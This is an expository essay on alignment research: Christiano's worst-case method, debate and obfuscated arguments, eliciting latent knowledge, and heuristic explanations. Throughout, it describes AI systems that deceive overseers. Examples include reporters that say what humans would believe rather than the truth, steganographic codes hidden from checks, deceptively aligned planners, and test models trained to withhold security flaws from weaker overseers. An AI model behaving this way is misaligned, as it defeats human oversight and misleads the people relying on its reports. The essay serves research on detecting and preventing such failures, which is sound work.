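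Christiano replied that he starts in much the same way, but wants the story to continue until something bad happens, and to explain what the model is thinking and why that leads it to kill anyone. He would first specify a particular model that does well in training and turns dangerous later. Then he would try to refute the story by looking for a different model that does even better in training, or that gradient descent would find more easily. If there is one, training would not produce the dangerous model, and the story fails.

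Shah's story can't fail this way, because it doesn't specify a model. It also doesn't help design the next scheme, because it applies equally to all of them. Still, Christiano conceded that nobody can fill in a billion parameters one at a time, so at some point he has to decide that a story is plausible enough. Shah said that they didn't really disagree. The method takes intuition and discretion, and he didn't feel able to apply it himself, but he meant this as a comment on his own abilities, not a judgment of the method.

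*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws mostly on conversations with Christiano, gives practical advice on reducing the need for discretion. It warns against discarding an algorithm because it seems "intuitively broken", and advises researchers to keep working until they can say exactly why it fails, which requires saying exactly what it was supposed to do. For example, if a sorting algorithm has to use fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons, you can run it on the list 4, 2, 1, 3 and check whether it uses fewer than 16, but no list can settle whether it is "fast enough". Test cases should be exact too. A string of 1,000 bits drawn from a stated distribution, which counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1, is a better test case than "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs".

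This kind of precision helps a researcher avoid rejecting a good scheme because of a failure story that could never happen. It does much less to help a researcher notice a story they have overlooked, and overlooking one could lead to a catastrophe.

### The comparison with early cryptography

In ordinary theoretical computer science, a worst case might be a network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly, and a theorist can write down every point and line. The worst cases in Christiano's method are stories about the world, which nobody can write down so completely. Christiano thinks this difference is real but mostly one of degree, and he compares his method to the beginnings of modern cryptography. Cryptographers at first told stories about how someone might learn about a secret. They only gradually turned these stories into definitions such as semantic security, which requires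 that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learn essentially nothing about a message from its encrypted form.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography, asked why the comparison with that field didn't make Christiano *more* pessimistic, as it had him. People have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano answered that such proofs usually leave out some attacks, which a theorist who looked for them could typically describe without much trouble. He thought the systems failed mostly because their builders didn't care enough about security to look. He added that alignment may be different, since developers are trying not to create an adversary in the first place. But he allowed that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where the experts' analysis had been subtly wrong, and this seems like the right test. Informal stories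 have matured into exact definitions in cryptography, but they may not do so in alignment, or not within the few years that Christiano thinks are available.

### Whether egregious misalignment is a strange failure

The first version of Christiano's post called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" and said it should be possible to avoid it whatever the empirical facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, found this description bizarre because he thought misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He wrote that nobody could describe a scheme for avoiding the problem in enough detail for an ordinary machine learning engineer to write a skeleton of the code, whereas a newcomer reading the post might conclude that a developer would have to add special code to get a misaligned AI.

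Christiano changed the wording and explained what he had meant. He gave the example of a malicious file that, when unzipped, could make your computer record your keystrokes and send them to a stranger. That may happen by default if programmers take no precautions, but it is a strange way for an unzipping program to fail, and competent programmers should be able to rule it out without knowing every fact about compression. He also denied that the default result of optimizing for almost anything must be the default result of people's attempts to build useful AI. Another commenter said similarly that most bridges people build stay up, even though most possible designs would fall down. Someone replied that this relies on at least one person being able to sketch a bridge that stands.

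The exchange matters for the 25–50% estimate because one of Christiano's reasons for it is his feeling that egregious misalignment is weird and avoidable. He conceded to Yudkowsky that a failure can be clearly different from what you want without being easy to avoid. That clear difference makes it sensible to aim for a worst-case guarantee, but it is weak evidence that one exists. The procedure doesn't depend on who is right, since both would reject a scheme with a plausible failure story.

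### How obfuscated arguments broke AI debate

Debate has been through the same cycle, with more mathematics and mostly through the work of other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. One splits its answer into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to attack, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving and his coauthors proved that debate could let a judge with little time decide extremely hard questions correctly, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

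Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and fixed several problems one by one. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the debate after that statement. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there's a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

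Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and splits the claim into two subclaims, that there is no such factor below X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range this way. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million final claims, and an opponent who attacks at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular false one.

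Barnes and Christiano did not think that this particular argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the test. But their debaters could do something similar for all the physics questions they studied, which worried them. A debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports their answer, and repeats. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. It took experiments with people to show how often a dishonest debater could exploit it, which is some evidence that paper counterexamples work best alongside experiments.

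### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded with a protocol in which the opponent never has to find the mistake. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Then, in each round,

- Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims;
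- Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims;
- Alice gains if these imply an error in the direction that Alice predicted, and loses if they imply one in the opposite direction;
- Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

At the end, a person judges the last claim directly. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds. She also gets an initial reward that depends on how probable Bob considered her answer.

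Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can call each subclaim 90% likely. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the subject of the debate. The first, provability, is that the question has a decomposition in which Alice can correctly answer every subclaim. The second is that this decomposition is *ρ*-stable, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. About a quarter of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is about 4. If the claim needs all 99 papers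 to be right, a single error is enough to reverse the result, so ρ is 99.

For debates with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things.

*Completeness.* If provability and stability each hold with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions, then Alice has a strategy that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ, earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful.

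*Soundness.* For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits Alice's average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

using a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's own abilities, where n is the length of the question and η can be as small as we like.

So an Alice who is right 60% of the time can earn only about 60% of what a fully honest Alice is guaranteed, and training that rewards Alice's payoff should favor correct answers. Soundness doesn't require stability, so if honest arguments are unstable, the protocol may fail to reward a true answer but still won't reward a false one. That makes it safer than the original debate, but it still fails Christiano's rule, which also counts an uncompetitive scheme as broken.

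In practice, the scheme also requires Bob to be able to use whatever Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the guarantee wouldn't hold against a stronger or very different Alice. People must judge the final claims correctly, and Irving agreed that systematic human bias could break the scheme. Bob's circuit grows very fast with the number of subclaims, q. With ten subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion.

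The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a usable way to find it, because the construction needs the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play prover-estimator games, and the models did not settle into the honest behavior that the theory predicts. They exploited weaknesses in the estimator or fell into strategies that conveyed no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the equilibrium and not how training would reach it, but it is an observed failure story for the scheme as a training method.

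### Arguments that depend on every step

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. Those included long, honest arguments that need nearly every step to be right, which the stability requirement rules out. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that people can make an argument stable if they have enough independent evidence for its basic claims. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, relying on it can make the debate unsafe.

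*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the protocol and showed how far this approach can go. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more. If 66 of 99 papers supposedly support a false claim, a random pick from the 66 hits a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. A full check would cover 99³ final claims, or nearly a million.

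The guarantee now holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside, needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments on such problems, so no protocol of this kind can do substantially better.

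This is close to the clear hard case that Christiano would accept as a success. Arguments that depend on every step are hard to check by debate, and cleverer rules won't change that unless researchers drop the black-box assumption or find a way to exploit the debaters' limits. Debate also can't bring out everything a model has learned because, as Barnes points out, some of it may have no supporting argument that people could follow. Iterated amplification fails for the same reason in Christiano's story about off-screen computers.

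## Eliciting latent knowledge and the counterexamples to proposed solutions

In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train a model to directly report what it knows, including facts like those about the off-screen computers. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a vast array of other devices, which people can't operate well enough to stop a skilled thief. So they build an AI system with these parts:

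- The *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next.
- The *planner* searches many sequences of actions for one whose predicted video people would rate highly.
- The *reporter* answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" by reading the predictor's internal state.

Without the reporter, this is the hacked-camera problem again. The planner may find actions that let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the camera with a picture of the room, and the predicted video will look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video without representing the trick. If people could ask the predictor about the trick, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked. They could also install more cameras. Christiano and his coauthors thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because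 it might lead to a permanent arms race between the owners and their own security system.

The reporter is an extra output attached to the predictor's computation. To stay competitive, the combined model must need about as much compute to train and run as the original and predict about as well. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. They would hope that a reporter trained to answer correctly in these cases also does so when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

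### Two reporters with the same loss

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people's understanding of the vault are each a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend directly on which, and probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. If some of the values are known, the network can be used to calculate how likely the others are. Here z stands for the predictor's variables, h for the human ones, v₁ for the video so far, a for the actions and v₂ for the video that the predictor forecasts.

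The *direct translator* answers from

h = τ(z),

where τ is a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human ones. If the predictor has a variable for every point in space, giving what is at that point, then τ can find the diamond by going through the points one at a time.

The *human simulator* ignores nearly all of z. It answers from

P_human(h | v₁, a, v₂),

which is what a person would conclude after watching the video.

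Suppose people believe that thieves succeed 1% of the time, and that one successful thief in a thousand manages to cover the camera with a flawless picture. If the video shows an undisturbed diamond, they put the chance of a theft at

(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99) ≈ 0.00001,

and answer that the diamond is there. The predictor can follow the actions in more detail, and may have worked out that a flawless picture is going up. The reporters then answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

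| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a badly fitted picture | Diamond, with the picture's edge visible | No | No |
| Theft behind a flawless picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, so these make up the training data. Both reporters get all three right, so gradient descent has no error to correct in either. Their answers differ only for the flawless picture. Training might happen to produce the direct translator, but worst-case analysis requires a reason to expect that.

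Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If the training data accidentally includes a theft that the picture doesn't show, people will label it "yes". The human simulator will match that label, and the honest answer will count as an error.

### Better training data

A natural response is to collect cases in which the truth differs from what an observer would believe. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool an observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits one, while the observer checks three others and concludes nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

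But a reporter could instead simulate a person who checks all hundred. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but would still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that people don't know. For this counterexample to work, the predictor has to understand things that no human knows, and the reporter has to reason well enough within human knowledge to match the operator's labels.

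AI assistants might fill the gap by teaching people what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope, and still found a counterexample. Gradient descent may need fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less compute than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the assistants had to be trained with about as many resources as the predictor, people with assistants would then know less than the predictor, and a reporter could simulate people with assistants. The counterexample requires only that some of the predictor's knowledge takes more resources to explain than to learn, which seems quite likely to me.

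*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proved a general result of this kind. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it believes, and it makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among models that do as well as possible in training, it may produce a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every model that remains optimal under all changes of circumstance behaves this way.

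The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper is stronger than their theorem, which shows that perfect feedback can't *guarantee* honesty but not how often it would produce honesty in practice. They also assume that the developers and the model use the same variables. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover training methods that inspect a model's internals and select some successful models over others.

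### When the concepts do not match

Christiano and colleagues also considered imitative generalization as another way to get better labels. As in Christiano's earlier analysis, it may leave people with a network that predicts the video well but has no variable for diamonds. People would still need to solve ontology identification, which means finding out how that network's variables correspond to human concepts.

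The usual illustration is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues didn't consider such a tidy mismatch very likely. An AI might also make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without representing individual people. Christiano's group worried most about messy mismatches, where the network's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts at all. They pointed out that researchers can recognize some of the structure inside large language models, but not a lot of the rest.

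People might well recognize the right translation if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens hand us the code that simulates our universe. Discovering the laws it encodes might take a civilization tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the code run, we might match it to everyday objects within a few years. But a developer needs an automatic procedure for finding the translation, and if the procedure selects candidates only by how well they match people's answers, it may return the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which a translation must exist, but it doesn't provide such a procedure.

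### Penalizing the human simulator

Since the training answers can't separate the two reporters, developers could use some other difference between them. They could train a reporter R to minimize

L(R) + λ·C(R),

where L is its loss on the questions, C measures something that a bad reporter should have more of, and λ sets how much C counts. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same L, so the one with the smaller C wins.

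The simplest choice for C is complexity. A reporter that simulates a person needs a complete model of how that person thinks, while a translator only needs a description of how the predictor represents the relevant concepts. For a question about diamonds, that description might be short. But if the predictor works at the level of fields or atoms, the description has to define molecules and solid objects before it can define diamonds. It might get longer as the predictor grows and its concepts get further from ours, while the human model stays the same length. The counterexample therefore assumes a predictor so large, or so alien, that translating even one concept takes a longer description than modeling a whole person.

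A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human network to answer even a simple question, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But a big enough predictor again provides a counterexample. If it has 10¹³ variables and most questions depend on many of them, the translator is slow because it has to read them. The counterexample also works only if the simulator is fast, so the training questions must require no very hard inference within the human network. Adding a question about an encrypted message wouldn't favor the translator, because it might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some cleverly chosen set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

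Developers could also penalize a reporter for depending on variables that the predictor calculates late. The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor calculates last, while the translator needs only the variables that concern the diamond. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" once the predictor has calculated that the thief takes it, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the camera will show the rip.

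In the counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and steals the diamond only if the rigging succeeds. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even before it's settled whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, the penalty may favor it. The counterexample assumes the predictor is so big that it's worth searching hard for a way to avoid computing another variable.

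A direct translator also works with only one predictor, since its dictionary would produce gibberish for any other, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Developers could therefore penalize reporters for being compatible with many predictors. But a bad reporter could include a description of one predictor and give nonsensical answers when paired with any other. That description can be short if the predictor is simple, as a simulation of physics might be, since a few laws can govern a huge number of atoms.

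Finally, people could look for contradictions between answers about different situations. For example, it would be suspicious if two nearly identical plans both involved tampering and the reporter mentioned it only in the one where a person could see it. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which set of answers would pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues regarded their argument for this counterexample as "very far from watertight", because making up consistent answers for many situations might take more computation than answering honestly.

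Many of these counterexamples rely on the possibility that translation keeps getting harder as the predictor grows, while the difficulty of simulating a person stays roughly fixed. A penalty could therefore produce honest reporters for years and then stop working on a larger model. The argument doesn't establish how large that model would be or whether anyone will build it. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

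### The 2022 prize contest

ARC then offered prizes for better proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people from the first 30 proposals, including Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC. A proposal could win if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

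The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers reveal only what a person would infer from the video, while a translator's carry information about what really happened.

The obvious way to cheat is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A reporter can vary its wording to pass information to the second model while telling people whatever they expect to hear. Some entrants blocked this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still choose among the many possible worlds that fit the video, and use the choice as a code. For example, it could crudely make up events on the dark side of the moon. This works only if the video leaves enough details unsettled and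 the reporter can easily encode information in them. ARC considered that a substantive extra assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes.

Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The world has changed very little since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers jump.

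Others wanted to train a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. Honesty may be the simplest policy when the predictor is weak, and each small update might then preserve it. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. In the counterexample, the predictor gradually adopts a second, different way of making predictions. A translator would need a whole new dictionary for it at once, while a simulator could handle it with little extra work.

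Several winners tried to restrict what the reporter could read. A reporter that chooses what to read can use the same shortcut as in the rigged-camera case. If it must always read the same places, it may find nothing useful, because a predictor could store a given fact almost anywhere. Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could no longer reveal what people would believe. ARC replied that the most compact summary might be the output of a human simulator, but it wasn't sure that a network could compute such a summary. It expected a real compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

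Abram Demski, who coauthored *Embedded Agency*, suggested using the reporter to edit the predictor's state. Developers would change the state until the reporter gave a different answer, for instance that a thief had taken the diamond, then rerun the predictor and check whether the other answers changed sensibly. A bad reporter could monitor one part of the state for signs of editing and, if it detected an edit, describe whatever a person would expect to follow.

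These counterexamples get more elaborate as the proposals improve, and some depend on rather contrived reporters. The builder-breaker rules allow this as long as the story is consistent, and no proposal survived. A later reviewer of *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of ELK, still considered the problem open.

Christiano and colleagues had also suggested an approach that doesn't depend on which reporter is simpler or faster to run. Both reporters may give consistent answers but for different reasons, so a method that could tell those reasons apart might distinguish the reporters. That would require an account of what counts as a reason for a network's behavior. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center published a paper on the presumption of independence, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK.

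### Where agency comes back

ELK requires no definition of an agent or a goal. People can ask whether the diamond is in the room without deciding whether the predictor wants anything or is lying. Christiano and colleagues list clarifying "agency" among the problems they were not working on, along with decision theory and Goodhart's law.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) restricts the problem to clear cases instead of defining knowledge. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. To show that a model knows a fact, a critic might point to a feature of its computation that improves the model's predictions because it tracks the fact. Ajeya Cotra explained in the comments on ARC's announcement that the thief's method can be beyond human understanding, as long as people understand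 what it means for the diamond to be gone.

Borderline cases don't count against a scheme. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair, piece by piece, with identical parts. A reporter doesn't have to determine whether it's still the same chair, but an answer that nothing had happened to the chair would be plainly wrong.

This is enough to reject the schemes proposed so far, since they all fail in cases that nobody would dispute. Theorists would probably need more to prove that a scheme works. When Friedl and colleagues formalized ELK, they defined an agent as a function from circumstances to policies, represented its beliefs as a causal model, and defined the honest answer as the answer the agent considers most probable. They add that their results apply equally to systems that aren't agents. So the formal version seems to need a theory of belief, which agent foundations researchers also want,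 but perhaps not a theory of goals.

The planner makes agency relevant again, because even a simple search can find plans on which the reporter fails. Suppose that for one plan in a billion, the video looks perfect and the reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. A planner that examines a trillion plans will find about a thousand of these and may well choose one. The reporter therefore has to be reliable on plans that a search has selected for looking good, which is much harder than being reliable on typical plans.

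In the vault example, developers write the search themselves and know its objective. A more competitive system might learn to plan during training, and the learned planner could be deceptively aligned. Christiano first became interested in ontology identification while thinking about this danger. He wanted to learn what a dangerous agent would know without training the agent. The predictor might also contain learned optimizers, such as goal-directed ways of drawing inferences. Christiano and colleagues had a rough hope of dealing with these by applying ELK again to any optimizer they found. They didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Nate Soares, who helped write MIRI's agenda, has objected that this kind of research avoids the hard part of alignment.

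Someone also has to tell the planner which futures are good. Christiano and colleagues propose that people judge only the near future. With the reporter's help, people would choose which possible version of themselves from a day ahead they would most trust to make decisions. That version would choose the next, and so on. The reporter would have to answer only mundane questions, such as whether a person on camera is real and unharmed. The people at the end of the chain would decide what to do with the distant future. The plan assumes that small errors at each step don't add up to something terrible. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already take this risk when they decide from day to day who they will become.

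### Experiments on models with secrets

Experiments can reveal failures in a scheme, including some that nobody had thought of, but they can't establish that it works for every network that training might produce. Few models have naturally occurring secrets that testers can verify, so researchers usually plant one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal state.

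In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added models that followed a hidden instruction or secretly knew the user's gender. The most effective method, writing the beginning of a reply and having the model complete it, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender but did much worse on the secret word. Methods that examined internal states helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so there may be no trace of it to find at that moment. A reporter would face the same limit, though a predictor that has just forecast the effects of tampering should be using the relevant facts.

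The closest practical relative of a reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. On these secret-keeping tests, the oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) beat all the earlier methods of reading internal states that the paper compared them with.

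Oracles can also learn not to report what they read. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) expected that training an oracle on a model's activations would make it better at finding that model's secret word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an ordinary oracle named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. Bersia and Gaintseva could still recover the word from inside the oracle, so the information had reached it and the oracle had learned not to express it. This shows that a trained reader can contain the right information and still give the wrong answer, so a developer relying on one would need to rule this out. The oracle isn't a human simulator, though, since no person's beliefs are involved.

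In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested an idea close to one that ARC received in the contest. They trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, with a reward that partly favored agreeing with the user. They labeled each example with how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels.

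ARC objected to proposals like this because a model might learn to predict what each labeled evaluator would say, and behave badly for a label that never occurred in training. In six of the nine runs, the model used the new label roughly as intended, which is mildly encouraging. In the other three, the original model's tendency to agree persisted. These failures occurred on one-digit sums, so the method is far from a worst-case solution.

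Easy tests can also make elicitation look better than it is. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that when a few rounds of prompting can extract a secret, a method's success is weak evidence of how it would do against a more capable model. They built a harder test, in which a model reviews code for security flaws and withholds those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. The original model reported 71% of these hard flaws and the overseer about 8%. The final test model reported none of them under any prompting method, even after ten rounds of questioning, although it still identified them in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did.

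After brief retraining, the test model reported between 3% and 8% of the hard flaws. The same retraining reduced the original model's score to between 24% and 32%, so the test model's low score is partly due to lost ability rather than concealment. Finke and colleagues built the test model to resist particular kinds of elicitation, and it stopped withholding flaws after much longer retraining.

This test resembles the vault more than the other tests do, because the overseer can't find most of the withheld facts unaided. But programmers already have a concept for every flaw it includes, so it doesn't involve ontology identification. The model also withholds these facts because researchers trained it to, whereas a human simulator could arise even when researchers use accurate labels and try to train a truthful reporter.

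## What counts as an explanation of a network's behavior

To tell whether a network is an honest reporter or a human simulator from the reasons for its answers, developers would need a definition of "reason" that a computer can apply to the network's weights. ARC's candidate is a heuristic explanation, a formal but less strict alternative to a proof that accounts for why a network behaves as it does. ARC has more recently called it a mechanistic estimate.

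An algorithm would take such an explanation as input and use it to calculate something useful, such as how often the network will fail, so people wouldn't have to be able to read it. Most mechanistic interpretability researchers, by contrast, look inside networks for parts whose function a person can understand. ARC doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand every structure that matters for safety. It also wants to account for all of a network's success in training, including the parts that nobody can interpret. Some of a language model's success comes from learning regularities such as "Obama" usually following "Barack", and ARC expects a full explanation to contain every such regularity the model has learned.

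### Why proof is too strict

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. It looks like the obvious tool here, since a computer can also check a proof that no person has read. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried it on a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They trained the transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved various lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the best possible bound. The shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between save steps by using some understanding of how the network works, but their bounds get looser as the proofs get shorter.

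The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that formal proof won't work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact. Suppose a neuron's input includes 10,000 small side effects from elsewhere in the network, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If the prover can't rule out that they all point in the same direction, the proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the side effects are independent and average zero, their total will rarely exceed 3. To use the smaller figure, the prover would have to show that the side effects are unrelated, and it is notoriously hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π.

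ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until someone points some out, and then to revise the estimate. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that approximated the side effects instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds. But an estimate might be wrong in either direction, so a developer can't rely on it the way they can rely on a lower bound.

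Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. When they trace how a neuron that detects curves feeds into another one, they assume that no unnoticed "anti-curve" neuron cancels the effect. ARC wants exact rules for making and withdrawing such assumptions.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build this style of reasoning on one rule. If you can estimate the averages of X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, you should guess that

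E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y]

and revise the guess if you find a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule, and borrow Tao's example of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million predicts about 6,250 twin prime pairs.

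The events "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 requires another correction. If it were independent for x and x + 2, the chance that 3 divides neither would be (2/3)² = 4/9. The real chance is 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Each larger prime requires a similar but smaller correction.

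| Primes included in the correction | Predicted pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| 2 | 12,500 |
| 2 and 3 | 9,400 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8,800 |
| All | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169. The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that even an ideal way of weighing arguments would sometimes have this problem. They add that someone looking for misleading arguments could usually find them. That would be a serious weakness if a deceptively aligned model could influence which arguments its overseers considered.

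The presumption can also fail completely. The same calculation predicts many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of these numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A heuristic estimate doesn't measure the chance that someone has overlooked a connection like this.

But heuristic estimates are far easier to get than proofs. The corrected formula predicts infinitely many twin primes, which mathematicians are far from proving. Han (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that the statistician Su Weijie used an internal OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186.

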